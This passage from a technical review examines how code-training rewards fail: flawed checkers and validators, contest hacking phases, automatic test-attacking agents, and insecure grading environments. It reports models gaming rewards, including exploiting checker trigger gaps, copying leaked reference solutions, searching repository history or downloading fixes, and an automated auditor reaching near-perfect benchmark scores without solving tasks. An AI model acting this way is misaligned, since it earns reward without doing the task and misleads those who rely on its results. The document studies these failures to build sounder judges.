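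The gap in the topological sort checker is harder to hit by accident, because a program has to print exactly $n$ valid vertex numbers while leaving out the particular vertices whose absence lets the output pass. A model that reasons about how the judge will probably test its output could still find the gap on purpose.

Gupta and Joshi tested when a model exploits such a gap. They altered a checker for arithmetic tasks so that a particular feature of the response triggered a false accept. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much the trigger raised its chance of reward. When the trigger was the word "python", the model really solved only 0.6% of tasks, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage.

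That last result may not carry over to hard programming problems. The model could solve most of the arithmetic tasks honestly, so a trick that worked half the time was a poor alternative. Under the replicator model, the same trick would spread on a problem where honest attempts pass 5% of the time.

### Correct programs that match the wrong answer

The opposite fault is to accept only the jury's exact answer when others are also correct. The three-vertex graph has three topological orders: 1 2 3, 1 3 2 and 3 1 2. A reference solution that always takes the lowest-numbered available vertex prints 1 2 3, so an exact comparison rejects a correct program that prints either of the other two.

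Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct but only four use the reference's rule. Training then makes the other twelve less likely, for a reason unrelated to the task. Over many problems, the policy would learn to match the references' arbitrary choices, such as taking the lowest number first or reporting the leftmost run. If it can't produce a match for a problem, no program passes and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

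The earlier mutant that replaced `run > best` with `run >= best` was equivalent to the good solution because both always print the same sum. If the problem also asks for the run of numbers that gives that sum, their outputs can differ. On the list 1, −1, 1, the original would report the first number and the mutant the last. Both answers are correct, but an exact comparison would fail one of them.

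Zheng and colleagues found that exact comparison rejected 59.01% of the known correct solutions to problems that need a checker. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on 1,200 problems where the reference solution failed exact comparison but passed a checker written by a language model. The table shows how often single attempts succeeded on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. It also includes results from a larger experiment in which only about 2,800 of 26,000 training problems needed checkers.

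| Training problems | Reward | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 25.1% | 27.2% |
| 1,200, all needing checkers | Exact comparison | 27.2% | 27.9% |
| 1,200, all needing checkers | Generated checkers | 33.2% | 32.4% |
| 26,000, mixed | Exact comparison | 37.2% | 34.1% |
| 26,000, mixed | Generated checkers | 38.2% | 36.0% |

The effect was largest in the first experiment because Zheng and colleagues chose problems on which exact comparison was known to fail. In the mixed experiment, the gains were one and two percentage points. The second set has 170 problems, so a two-point gain is about three problems, which could be chance.

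Developers have tried several ways to manage without checkers. The AlphaCode developers looked for tests on which correct human programs gave at least five different outputs, or gave two outputs that each came from several programs. About a quarter of their validation problems had such tests. They treated the most common output as the only correct one and acknowledged that this could underestimate the model. If the same rule were used as a reward, a policy would learn to make whatever arbitrary choice most contestants make.

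The benchmark *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves out every problem that needs a special checker. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a training set that did the same would lose perhaps a quarter of its problems, including most that ask the program to construct something.

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead filters individual inputs, keeping one only if two reference solutions give the same output. This removes many inputs with several right answers, but two solutions can agree just because they choose among right answers in the same way. If both report the leftmost run, the list 1, −1, 1 passes the filter, and exact comparison would still fail a correct program that reports the last number. *Klear-CodeTest* therefore also generates checkers.

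### Checkers written by language models

A contest has perhaps a dozen problems, so people can write and test each checker. HARDTESTS has about 6,800 problems that need one, and it used a language model to write the checkers. It asked the model for a function that takes the input and two outputs and decides whether the outputs are equivalent, for example by comparing them as sets when order doesn't matter. The model has to apply this advice with care, because comparing two topological orders of a graph as sets would accept any wrong order that lists the same vertices.

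Fu and colleagues added a review step, in which a model that has written a checker is prompted again to find and correct its faults. They tested this on 700 problems that need checkers, counting a checker as valid if it passed more than 95% of 100 generated tests. The review raised the number of valid checkers from 334 to 426, leaving 274 problems without one. If passing a test only meant accepting a correct output, a checker that accepted everything would also count as valid.

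Zheng and colleagues used a stronger test, comparing generated checkers with human-written ones on 27 difficult problems with 269 correct and 260 wrong submissions. The best model's checkers had a TPR of 96.3% and a TNR of 88.5%, and the lowest rates for any model were 90.0% and 84.2%. If only 5% of a policy's programs were correct and its mistakes resembled those in the sample, even the best checkers would give about seven in ten of their rewards to wrong programs. The sample is small and deliberately hard, so results may be better on ordinary problems.

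The checkers in Klear-CodeTest and ScaleBox also return only yes or no, so they lose the Fail verdict. ScaleBox skips the checker when the output matches the reference exactly. This saves time, but if the reference is wrong, every program that makes the same mistake can earn reward without anyone noticing. A training system could keep Fail as a third result that gives no reward, removes the problem from that training step and alerts a person. An output that appears better than the jury's may come from a wrong reference or from a policy that has found a gap in the checker, and both are worth investigating.

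### Attacking a checker from both sides

*AutoCode* chooses a checker the same way it chooses a validator, by testing three candidates on 40 cases that a language model wrote. Each case has a valid input, the reference output, another output that looks reasonable but may be wrong, and the verdict the checker should give. The cases are fixed before the checkers exist, so the model can't tailor them to a particular checker's weaknesses.

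*CodeHacker* describes a calibration phase that does target them. A language model writes a checker, then a model reads the checker's code and proposes an input with two outputs, a wrong one that looks right and a right one that looks wrong. For the three-vertex graph, good choices would be "1 2 2" and "3 1 2". If the checker accepts the first or rejects the second, the pipeline adds the case to the instructions for writing the checker and asks for a new one. The process ends when a checker judges a set number of cases in a row correctly.

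Both kinds of attack are needed because a checker that accepts everything would pass a test made only of right outputs, and one that rejects everything would pass a test made only of wrong outputs.

The attacking model can also be wrong about which outputs are correct. If it labelled "1 2 2" as a valid order, the next checker might be worse than the last. To prevent this, the pipeline restricts these attacks to small inputs, makes the model work out the correct output step by step, and has a second model check the result before any change to the checker.

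One of the paper's examples is a Codeforces problem about splitting a phone number into groups of two or three digits separated by hyphens. The checker in CodeContests+ deleted spaces and then split the output at the hyphens, using a C++ function that ignores an empty group at the end. For the number 1234, it would therefore accept "12-34-". The repaired checker reads every character and rejects the extra hyphen. A program that made this mistake would still have solved nearly all of the problem, so the gap is much less dangerous than the one in the topological checker. The cause is similar, though, because the code that reads the output discarded the evidence of an error.

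The same phase attacks validators with invalid inputs that look valid and valid inputs that look invalid. In CodeContests+, it found validators that rejected valid inputs and others that accepted invalid ones. One problem allowed memory blocks of size $2^b$ with $b$ from 0 to 29, but the validator rejected $b=0$, so no test could include a block of size 1. Another problem limited the number of friendships in a social network to 100,000, but its validator allowed almost 2 million. A correct program that was fast enough for the stated limit could still run out of time on a test that exceeded it.

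People had to repair the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on problems rated above 2000 on Codeforces. But they also reviewed every validator and checker that the calibration had changed, so the result does not show that the method is safe without human review. On 1,000 problems that need a checker, the improved checkers modestly raised the TNR, from 82.1% to 84.0%, and the TPR, from 95.5% to 96.6%.

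A run of failed attacks shows only that one model found nothing more in a limited number of attempts. A policy in training may find more, so it would be sensible to repeat the attacks during training, using outputs from the current policy.

### When checking is as hard as solving

The cases that needed human repair usually involved checks that required a difficult algorithm. For example, a validator may have to confirm that a graph contains a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every vertex exactly once. A checker may have to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, or identical except for the names of their vertices.

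For many problems, a checker can easily verify only part of the answer. Zlobober's main example asks for the heaviest path between two vertices that visits no vertex twice. The checker can quickly confirm that the path exists and add up its weight, but to confirm that no heavier path exists, it would have to solve the problem, for which no fast general method is known. It compares the weight with the jury's instead, so its verdict on whether the path is the heaviest is only as reliable as the jury's solution. Similarly, if a problem asks whether a Hamiltonian path exists, a program can print the path to prove a "yes", but there is usually no short proof it can print for a "no", so the checker has to rely on the jury's answer.

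The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way around this in the late 1980s. Their checker doesn't need a trusted answer, but it may run the program again on other inputs. It must almost always pass a program that is correct on every input, and almost always reject one that gives a wrong output on the input being checked. If the program is right on that input but wrong on others, the checker may pass or reject it. This suits a reward, because such a program should not be rewarded.

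Graph isomorphism is their best-known example. Suppose a program says that graphs A and B are different. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its vertices, and asks the program whether the result is the same as A. If the graphs are different, a correct program will say yes for a shuffled A and no for a shuffled B. If they are the same, nothing in the shuffled graph shows which one it came from, so the program can only guess. Over 20 rounds, a wrong program has about one chance in a million of guessing right every time.

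The method works because shuffling the names produces many versions of the question that the program can't distinguish. The heaviest-path problem has no equally simple trick. A setter can still use small graphs, where a slow program can try every path, but for large graphs the checker depends on the jury's answer.

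## Hacking phases and tests aimed at particular programs

Problem setters write most of their tests before anyone submits a program, so they have to guess what mistakes contestants will make. Someone who can read a submission has less to guess. For example, anyone who reads the zero-start program for the run-sum problem will soon think of testing it on a list with only negative numbers. Codeforces and Topcoder, an older contest site, reward contestants for reading each other's programs and finding inputs that make them fail.

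### Attacks during a round

In a standard Codeforces round, which lasts two hours, the judge at first runs each submission only on a few tests called pretests. According to the original rules, there are 2 to 10 pretests, and they usually omit the largest inputs and the awkward cases. The judge runs the main test set after the round ends.

In between, according to MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, a contestant whose program has passed the pretests can lock the problem. Locking gives up the right to submit again but lets the contestant read the programs of the others in the same "room", a random group of about 40 people. The contestant can then propose a test meant to make one of those programs fail, either by typing it in or by supplying a generator. The judge ignores the attempt if the input breaks the constraints, and otherwise runs the program on it. The contestant gains 100 points if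 the program fails and loses 50 if it passes, in rounds where the easiest problem is worth at most 500 points.

The author of the hacked program loses all the points for that problem but can submit a corrected program unless they have also locked the problem. The judge adds the new test to that contestant's pretests without revealing it. After the round, the judge runs every remaining program on the main test set, and a program must pass every test to score.

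Topcoder has separate phases for writing programs and attacking them. Contestants usually have 75 minutes to write programs, then a five-minute break, then a 15-minute challenge phase, when they can read and attack the programs in their room. A successful challenge earns 50 points and a failed one loses 25. Topcoder adds each successful challenge to the final tests, which all remaining submissions must pass.

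On both sites a successful attack gains twice as many points as a failed one loses, so attacking raises a contestant's expected score only if the chance of success is above one in three. A commenter on the original Codeforces rules argued that the penalty would also stop people from flooding the judge with attempts. Both sites ban deliberately unreadable code, because contestants can't attack a program they can't follow.

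### Attacks after a round

The first rules for Codeforces' Educational Rounds, which are meant for learners, gave any visitor 24 hours after the round to attack any complete solution. Visitors could copy the code and run it on their own computers, which the standard rules forbid. They neither gained nor lost points for hacking. Codeforces added every successful contest hack to the official tests, then ran all the complete solutions again before the standings became final. Codeforces (2024), which announces a round for less experienced contestants, gives a shorter period of 12 hours, as does awoo (2026) for a recent Educational Round.

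The site later added a third arrangement, which MikeMirzayanov calls uphacking. For a week after almost any round, contestants in the higher division may attack any program from it. A successful test applies to all future submissions, but contest results do not change. One commenter resubmitted an accepted contest program in a replay of the same contest and got Wrong Answer.

Hacking now plays a smaller part in some standard rounds. *Hacking (as a CF feature) does not fit modern competitive programming* reports that a coordinator told its author, who was preparing a round, that the pretests should equal the final tests. The author's impression, given without data, is that nearly all successful hacks during a round now come from rare cases in which the setters missed one popular wrong solution. djm03178 adds that some rounds have switched off hacking for their easier problems, even after the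 round, while open hacking still produces hundreds of successes on some problems. namespace_std reports that one of their own programs stored large numbers in a type too small for them and still passed every final test, and that nobody could add the missing test because hacking was switched off.

### What makes a contest hack succeed

*CodeHacker* formally states three conditions for a successful hack. The input must obey the problem's constraints, the judge must accept the reference solution on that input, and the judge must not accept the target program on it. The attacker supplies only the input, so a mistake by the attacker about the correct answer does no harm.

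The organisers' own programs can still be wrong. According to a guide by djm03178, the attacker neither gains nor loses anything from an invalid input or an "Unexpected verdict". Readers of the uphacking announcement asked how anyone could attack the setters' own solution. A commenter replied that the site assumes the solution is correct and reports a system failure if it is not.

A lenient validator can let a series of bad tests through. According to a user's comment on a post by I_am_Polish_Girl, some tests for one problem in a 2023 round contained a query with *x* = 0, which the statement forbade. The organisers removed those tests, cancelled the contest hacks that relied on the same value, and rejudged every submission.

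### A fault that random tests almost never reveal

Reading the code matters most when a program fails on very few inputs. Hashing is the standard example. Comparing long strings letter by letter is slow, so many programs turn each string into a number, its hash, and compare the numbers. One common formula treats the letters as numbers $a_0, a_1, \dots$, with a = 0, b = 1 and so on, and computes

$$h(a)=\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}a_j\,q^j\Big)\bmod p,$$

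where $L$ is the length of the string and the programmer chooses the base $q$ and the modulus $p$. Two different strings can have the same hash. With $q=10$ and $p=97$, "ak" gives 0 + 10 × 10 = 100 and "da" gives 3 + 0 × 10 = 3. Both leave a remainder of 3, so the program would treat them as the same string.

Real programs often use a modulus of about a billion, so two random strings have about a one in a billion chance of colliding. A test with 100 random strings contains 4,950 pairs, so about one such test in 200,000 would expose the fault. But collisions must exist, because there are about 8 billion seven-letter strings and only about a billion possible hashes.

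An attacker who can see $q$ and $p$ in the code can calculate a collision. If the letters of two strings differ by the amounts $d_0, d_1, \dots$, the strings collide exactly when $\sum_j d_j q^j$ is a multiple of $p$. The differences must not all be zero, and each must lie between −25 and 25 to correspond to a pair of letters. *CodeHacker* finds them with lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors among whole-number combinations of given vectors. Each vector contains the sum's remainder modulo $p$, multiplied by a very large number, followed by the differences. The shortest vector then usually has a remainder of zero and small differences.

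For a smaller modulus, the agent hashes random strings until two match. It has an even chance of finding a match after about $1.18\sqrt{p}$ strings, or roughly 75,000 for a modulus of 4 billion. A contest test with that many random strings could also expose the program by chance. Random strings are unlikely to match when the modulus is near $2^{64}$, but lattice reduction still works.

A test made this way breaks only programs with the same base and modulus, whereas one all-negative list breaks every version of the zero-start program. Contestants can protect themselves by choosing the base at random each time the program runs. In a comment on the Codeforces rules, one contestant asked about another defence, deriving the random numbers from over 1,000 characters of text that nobody would have time to retype during the round. This defence makes a program harder to attack but doesn't make it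 more correct.

### Collecting attacks and paying for them

Hort and Moonen gathered 288,617 tests from years of Codeforces hacks. Each test broke a real program, and together they cover 5,578 problems, with about 52 tests per problem. Codeforces' public interface does not provide the programs that attackers targeted, so the dataset matches tests with programs by running them, and it includes source code for only 2,196 breakable submissions. The tests also reflect the faults that people chose to look for, often under time pressure.

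Developers can also pay people to write such tests. AetherCode (2025), a benchmark of problems from leading programming competitions, used 67 human experts. According to *CodeHacker*, hand-made tests separate correct from incorrect programs very well. However, they cost too much for a training set with tens of thousands of problems.

Language models could do the hacking more cheaply if they are good at it. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests hacking separately from writing and repairing programs. Its benchmark uses real submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a contest site whose own judge decides whether a hack has worked.

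### An automatic attacker

After *CodeHacker*'s agent repairs a problem's validator and checker, it turns to the submissions. A language model analyzes the problem statement and the target program. It can run the target on small inputs to test for a suspected flaw, and it can use Python to count the steps a program would need or check whether a number would overflow. For the slow run-sum program, it could count the runs in the longest allowed list and write a generator for such a list.

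The agent first tries an input aimed at the weakness it has identified, and revises it up to five times as results come back. If that fails, it uses stress tests, which are large, random or oddly structured inputs. For programs that use a fixed hash, it calculates a collision.

The table shows how often the agent broke its target with different language models.

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
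|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.8% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.4% | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.4% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 35.7% | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.6% | 10.0% |

Switching off reasoning cut the success rate by about half or more in all three models that allowed it, probably because the agent has to work backwards from a fault to a valid input that triggers it. The agent's other parts mattered much less. With GPT-5 mini, removing the feedback between attempts lowered the rate from 51.4% to 46.6%, and removing the preliminary study of the target lowered it to 49.9%. The hash attack applied to about 0.4% of the submissions and broke all of those.

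On 1,000 problems that need a custom checker, each repair to the CodeContests+ test sets changed the accuracy as follows.

| Tests | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ as published | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With repaired validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With repaired checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With contest hacks as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

Better validators lowered the TNR because they removed invalid inputs, some of which had made wrong programs fail. Once those tests were gone, the programs passed. The drop is small because 99.66% of the CodeContests+ tests were already valid in the larger sample of 2,000 problems that these problems came from.

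The contest hacks then cut the share of wrong programs that pass from 15.96% to 3.95%. The TPR also fell slightly, which *CodeHacker* attributes to hidden bugs in programs that the dataset had labelled correct. Expert programmers inspected 600 of the generated tests and found that all were valid and broke their targets. This supports the explanation, although the experts checked the tests and not the programs that had lost their "correct" label.

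### Scored on the programs it attacked

The jump to 96.05% is less impressive than it looks, because the TNR was measured partly on the programs the agent targeted. Those targets were submissions that the CodeContests+ tests accept and the official tests reject, and the TNR counts all the officially wrong submissions in the dataset. The paper describes no set of wrong programs withheld from the agent.

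Before the last step, 15.96% of the wrong programs still passed. If the agent had attacked all of them and broken 64.8%, the TNR would have risen to 94.4% even if no test broke any program but its target. The final TNR therefore largely reflects the agent's success rate. The comparison with HARDTESTS and TACO, which score 75.4% and 85.5% on the same problems, is also unequal because their developers built them without seeing these programs.

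A judge used in training needs tests that catch programs nobody has attacked yet. *CodeHacker* reports that a test written for one submission frequently broke others, since people make the same mistakes. There is some independent support for this, because several language models had success rates between 1.7 and 3.5 percentage points lower under the new tests than under the old ones. For DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, the rate fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of the programs that had passed now failed. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, it fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, or about 7% of the passing programs.

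So attacks on human programs produce tests that also catch mistakes in model-written programs, and they catch more mistakes from weaker models. But the TNR can't be calculated from these results, because nobody knows how many wrong programs still passed. The paper also notes that GPT-5 mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash under the stricter tests, but the two were only 0.2 points apart both before and after.

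### EvolveCoder: a vote in place of a reference solution

Because a policy's programs change, unlike the fixed set in CodeContests+, several groups have built systems that keep attacking new ones. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) started with 75,084 problems from five collections and removed near-duplicates. GPT-4.1 mini then rewrote each remaining problem in a harder form and wrote about 20 tests for it, each with an input and an expected answer. The original reference solution can't check those answers because it may not solve the rewritten problem.

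For each problem, eight other models wrote eight programs each, 64 in all. In each of three rounds, the test-writing model saw some of these programs along with their results. It wrote one set of tests to break the two best programs and the three that disagreed most with each other, and another set to tell apart five programs that behaved alike. After three rounds, the average problem had about 35 tests, up from about 11 after the first filtering, and the eight models' single attempts succeeded 31.2% of the time, down from 43.8%.

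The drop in pass rate alone doesn't show that the tests improved. Suppose 30% of the programs are correct, and the original tests pass all of those and 19.7% of the wrong ones, which gives the initial pass rate of 43.8%. If the new tests rejected nearly all the wrong programs that had been passing, the pass rate would drop to 31.2% and precision would rise from 68% to 96%. The pass rate would drop just as far if the new tests rejected none of those wrong programs and 42% of the correct ones, but precision would fall to 56%. Ruan and colleagues accept that a lower pass rate does not by itself mean better tests, and they point to gains in later training as further evidence. They also acknowledge that they can't guarantee the tests are right.

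Their main protection against bad tests is to discard any test that fewer than 10% of the 64 programs pass, on the assumption that its expected answer is probably wrong. This removes many bad tests, but when most programs make the same mistake, it can also drop a correct test and keep a wrong one. If 58 of the programs for the run-sum problem start from zero and six are correct, a test with the list −3, −1, −2 and the right answer, −1, would have a pass rate of 9.4%, so the filter would drop it. The same list with the wrong answer, 0, would have a pass rate of 90.6%, so that test could stay and fail all six correct programs.

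### Code-A1: two models with opposite rewards

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write programs and another to write tests that those programs fail. For each question, the first model writes eight programs. The second reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests for it, or 320 tests per question in a single step. The first model is rewarded more when its programs pass more tests, and the second is rewarded more when those programs fail more of them.

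One model needs to write the programs and another the tests, because a model that did both could write easy tests and collect the reward for passing them. Contests have a related problem with programs that contain deliberate mistakes, and the uphacking rules forbid contestants from attacking these programs.

Code-A1 gets the expected answers by running each proposed input through a trusted solution. It discards the test if the solution crashes and corrects the predicted answer if it is wrong. This satisfies the second condition for a contest hack, but Code-A1 has no validator to enforce the first. The solution would run without an error on a forbidden input, such as the list containing only −5000, and the resulting test could fail a correct program.

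Half of the test-writing model's reward depends on how many of its tests are valid, and the other half on how hard they are. To judge difficulty, Code-A1 keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier programs failed for each question. If $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are the program's pass rates on the stored tests and the new ones, the difficulty score is

$$\tfrac12\,(P_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{new}}+1).$$

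It rises when the new tests are harder than the stored ones. The program-writing model's reward is the average of its pass rates on the new and stored tests, so old mistakes still lower its reward while it works on new ones.

But Code-A1 removes a test from the book once the current programs pass it, while Codeforces keeps a successful contest hack permanently. If the policy stopped writing the zero-start program and later started again, Code-A1's test-writing model would have to find an all-negative list again. Despite these gaps, the trained program-writing models matched or beat models trained on human-written tests, at sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

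### ACE: attacks without an expected answer

In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), one model alternates between writing programs and writing inputs to break them. An attack counts only if the program crashes or runs out of time, so the test needs no expected answer. An input is useful if it breaks some of the 16 programs written for a problem but not others. If it breaks them all, the researchers discard it as probably invalid.

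No attack of this kind can expose the zero-start program, because it always finishes without an error and within the time limit. ACE therefore also runs every program on the existing tests, which have trusted answers. To become a training example, a program must pass at least 80% of those tests, survive at least 30% of the attacks, and be among the two best of the 16.

Dropping the inputs that break every program does not remove all the invalid ones. For instance, an empty list, which the problem forbids, crashes one correct run-sum program but not another, so it would count as a useful test under ACE. Huang, Yu and Wei discard inputs that violate the specification but don't describe a validator for finding them. In a sample of 100 attacks, about a quarter used unusual spacing or line layouts, which a contest validator would often reject.

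The policy can also learn to survive attacks without fixing anything. In Python, a program can catch its own errors and print an arbitrary answer instead of crashing. Huang, Yu and Wei warn that training may encourage this. A contest judge would reject most such programs because it also checks the output.

The table compares the four systems with a Codeforces round.

| System | Programs under attack | Source of the expected answer | Check on the input |
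|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces round | Rivals' submissions | Setters' solution | Validator |
| CodeHacker | Human submissions that weak tests accept | Reference solution | Repaired validator |
| EvolveCoder | 64 programs from eight fixed models | The test-writing model, then a vote | The same vote |
| Code-A1 | The policy's current programs | Reference solution | Reference solution must not crash |
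| ACE | The policy's current programs | None for the attacks | Some programs must survive |

CodeHacker is closest to contest practice but does not follow a changing policy. The two systems that do follow one have weaker input checks. A developer could add a contest validator to Code-A1, since it already has a trusted solution.

### Would a hacking phase make rewards safer?

The case for a hacking phase in training depends on four conditions: the attackers can read the programs, they earn reward only for real faults, each fault is checked against a trusted answer, and the programs they attack resemble those the policy will write later. If all four hold, the attackers' tests should reject more of the policy's wrong programs.

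Reading the code clearly helps with faults like hash collisions, but it may matter less in general. ACE's attacker sees only the problem statement and learns from which of its earlier inputs caused failures. Replacing it with a random test generator lowered the trained model's success rate on CodeContests problems from 34.8% to 30.7%. (The paper's main results give 46.7% for what appears to be the same full version, so these two figures are mainly useful for comparison with each other.) An attacker can therefore improve without reading the code, provided it gets feedback.

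A training system also can't assume that code will be readable. Contests disqualify people for obscuring their programs, but rewarding a policy whenever attackers fail can encourage code that is hard to follow. CodeHacker offers some protection because it runs the target program as well as reading it.

It is hard to reward an attacker only for finding real faults. Contest sites penalize failed attacks, and GRPO does something similar implicitly, because any set of tests that scores below its group's average has a negative advantage. But an attacker earns its reward whenever the target and the reference solution disagree, which can also happen because the input is invalid or the reference is wrong. Training would then teach the attacker to look for faults in the judge, which is reward hacking by the attacker instead of the policy. A trained model could do this on thousands of problems, far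 more than the one or two where a human contestant might.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about a trusted answer. A validator blocks invalid inputs, and a second solution, preferably slow and simple, can reveal errors in the reference. When the two solutions disagree, the attacker should earn nothing and a person should review the problem, much as Codeforces does with an unexpected verdict. EvolveCoder's vote is a poor substitute because it accepts any mistake that most models share, and a policy is likely to make the same mistakes.

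The fault determines how closely the attacked programs must resemble the policy's later ones. An all-negative list will catch the zero-start program whoever writes it, but a hash collision works only against one choice of constants. Old attacks also provide little information about strategies that appear only in the middle of training, so a fixed set of targets, as in CodeHacker and EvolveCoder, slowly goes out of date. Repeating the attacks on samples from the current policy would solve this but require more compute.

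Even then, the judge has to keep the tests. Suppose a shortcut always passes the ordinary tests, but an attacker breaks it 65% of the time. If the judge discards the attacker's tests after each visit to the problem, the shortcut still passes 35% of the time, and under the replicator model it would spread on a problem where honest attempts pass 5% of the time. If the judge keeps every successful test, one successful attack is enough to remove the shortcut, and five independent attacks would leave it about a 0.5% chance of surviving. Real attacks are not independent, since some programs defeat the same attacker every time, but permanent tests at least remove the shortcuts the attacker can break.

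Attacks help most when they come before the reward is assigned, as in Code-A1, because training updates are hard to undo. Later attacks are more like uphacking, which protects the judging of future submissions without changing past results.

Special-casing should be the easiest reward hack to target. A reader can recognise a table of stored answers at once, and almost any valid input missing from the table will break the program. But a program that tampers with the grading may pass the attacker's test along with the others.

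## Keeping tests hidden, fresh and out of the program's reach

A judge needs both thorough tests and secure grading, where a program can influence the verdict only through its answers. A judge can have one without the other. Suppose one judge for the run-sum problem has 1,000 well-chosen tests but keeps the expected answers in a folder that the submission can read. A program that copies those answers passes every test. Another judge keeps its files on a separate machine but has only one test, the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2. Nobody can tamper with the files, but the zero-start program still passes.

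### What contests separate and training often joins

In a contest, a sandboxed submission receives only an input from the judge and returns only an output. The checker and the expected answers stay outside the sandbox. A program written to cheat can print anything, but the checker reads the output as text and never runs it. The program could interfere with the judging only through a fault in the sandbox or the checker, like the one that let "nan" through.

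Training judges often lack part of this separation. To save time, a judge may load the submission as a function and call it directly. The submission then shares a process and its memory with the code that compares the answers, and it can change that code. In other setups, the model works as an agent with a command line inside a container, a closed environment with its own files, and the tests later run in the same container. Anything the model left there can affect the tests, including edited test files, replaced tools and programs that are still running.

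*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. The agents had administrator rights in the container and could rewrite almost any file, so the researchers trusted nothing inside it. They kept the reference answers on a separate server and added the hidden tests to the container only at grading. The server also compared the container's tools with a record from the start of the task. Grading entirely on that server would have been simpler, but the agents' code would then have run next to the answers.

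One of their safeguards, an inner sandbox meant to confine each finished program during grading, had never worked. It failed to start, and the grader silently ran the programs without it. The researchers discovered this when an agent that was supposed to write a server in Rust submitted a program that launched a server written in Python. A simple precaution is to submit a program that tries to open a forbidden file and check that the attempt fails.

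Another approach is to run the tests in a clean container. The system in *Train What You Deploy* (2026) extracts the model's code changes and applies them in a new container before testing, so edited tools and leftover processes stay in the first one. But the extracted changes may include a file that alters how the test software reports its results. *One to More, More to One* (2026) therefore describes passing on only a cleaned set of source changes. *sudo L7* (2026) adds that the grade should come directly from the grader's output, not from a file the model could have written.

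Isolation rules out some tasks because they need something it blocks. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) applies the same isolation in training and evaluation, and only 483 of the 500 problems in one benchmark remained usable, though a few of the other 17 had unrelated defects.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Benchmarks for coding agents use much the same judges as training, and many of these benchmarks are insecure. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automatic auditor that has a coding agent read a benchmark's code, list the weak points and write an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

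BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The most damaging flaws were running the agent and the grader in a shared environment and trusting results that the agent's code could alter. Flaws in the scoring rules were more common but often affected only one task, whereas a shared environment usually exposed every task.

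The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost every repair stopped the original exploit, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two. These four benchmarks had kept the agent being tested well apart from the grader from the start. Where the two ran in the same process, BenchJack kept finding ways around the patches, because the patches left the grader within the agent's reach.

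The audit shows what a determined attacker can do after reading the grader's code, but it does not measure how often a policy does it. As with attacks on checkers, a final rate of zero does not prove that no flaws remain. *MiMo-V2.6* also reports attacking its environments until a hacking agent could find no exploit in any of them. Yet in 519 of 2,698 tasks from an open MiMo coding environment, Zarov and colleagues found the finished implementation on another branch of the project's history. These tasks may not be the versions that the developers had hardened.

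In the same audit, Wang and colleagues recommend a simpler check, which is to run an agent that submits nothing and treat any score above zero as a flaw.

### Copying a correct solution

Only secure grading helps against a model that finds the reference solution and submits it. Even perfect tests cannot detect this, because the program is correct. The judge is right to accept it, but the model has earned reward without doing the task.

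*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this while training a 27-billion-parameter model. In one group of tasks, CodeWorld, the model has to add features to existing software by following a requirements document. The researchers had removed the features from the source code, but copies survived elsewhere in the container, for instance in installed packages. In one early run, the model used these copies in 12.33% of its CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward.

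Together, the two figures show how strongly the reward favoured copying. If a share $P$ of all attempts earned reward, the success rates were

$$\frac{0.4284\,P}{0.1233}\ \text{with copying}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.5716\,P}{0.8767}\ \text{without it.}$$

Whatever $P$ was, copying succeeded about 5.3 times as often. Under the replicator model, it would have kept spreading.

Zhang and colleagues removed the leftover copies and the parts of the version history that exposed fixes. They also began protecting the test files and restoring them before grading. They do not report how often the model copied after these changes.

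Blocking one route to a solution can also lead a model to use another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from a set of repair tasks, 24 of 66 attempts in one audit downloaded the project or its fix from the internet instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models still look for the answer when there is none to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects, including Linux, and each model attempted each task three times. The models could read the code but not change it. Gui blocked the network and removed every later version of the code from each project's history.

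Nearly every model searched anyway. Some looked through the history for later versions, some examined the underlying storage for deleted ones, and some searched the rest of the disk for a newer copy or the hidden tests. Eight of the nine models came from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. The ninth, Claude Opus 4.8, was flagged only for looking up installed packages on a task about a build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui did not test any GPT or Qwen models.

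Models searched more often on tasks they solved only some of the time, and they never searched on two of the 20 tasks. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that the project had published a fix and tried to download it. When that and its other searches failed, it worked out the fix from the code. Isolation can therefore lead a model that tries to cheat to solve the task honestly instead.

Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, especially given the leaks that Zhang and colleagues found, but the study does not compare models with different training histories. Some searches may also have been ordinary work, since engineers look at newer versions of a project too.

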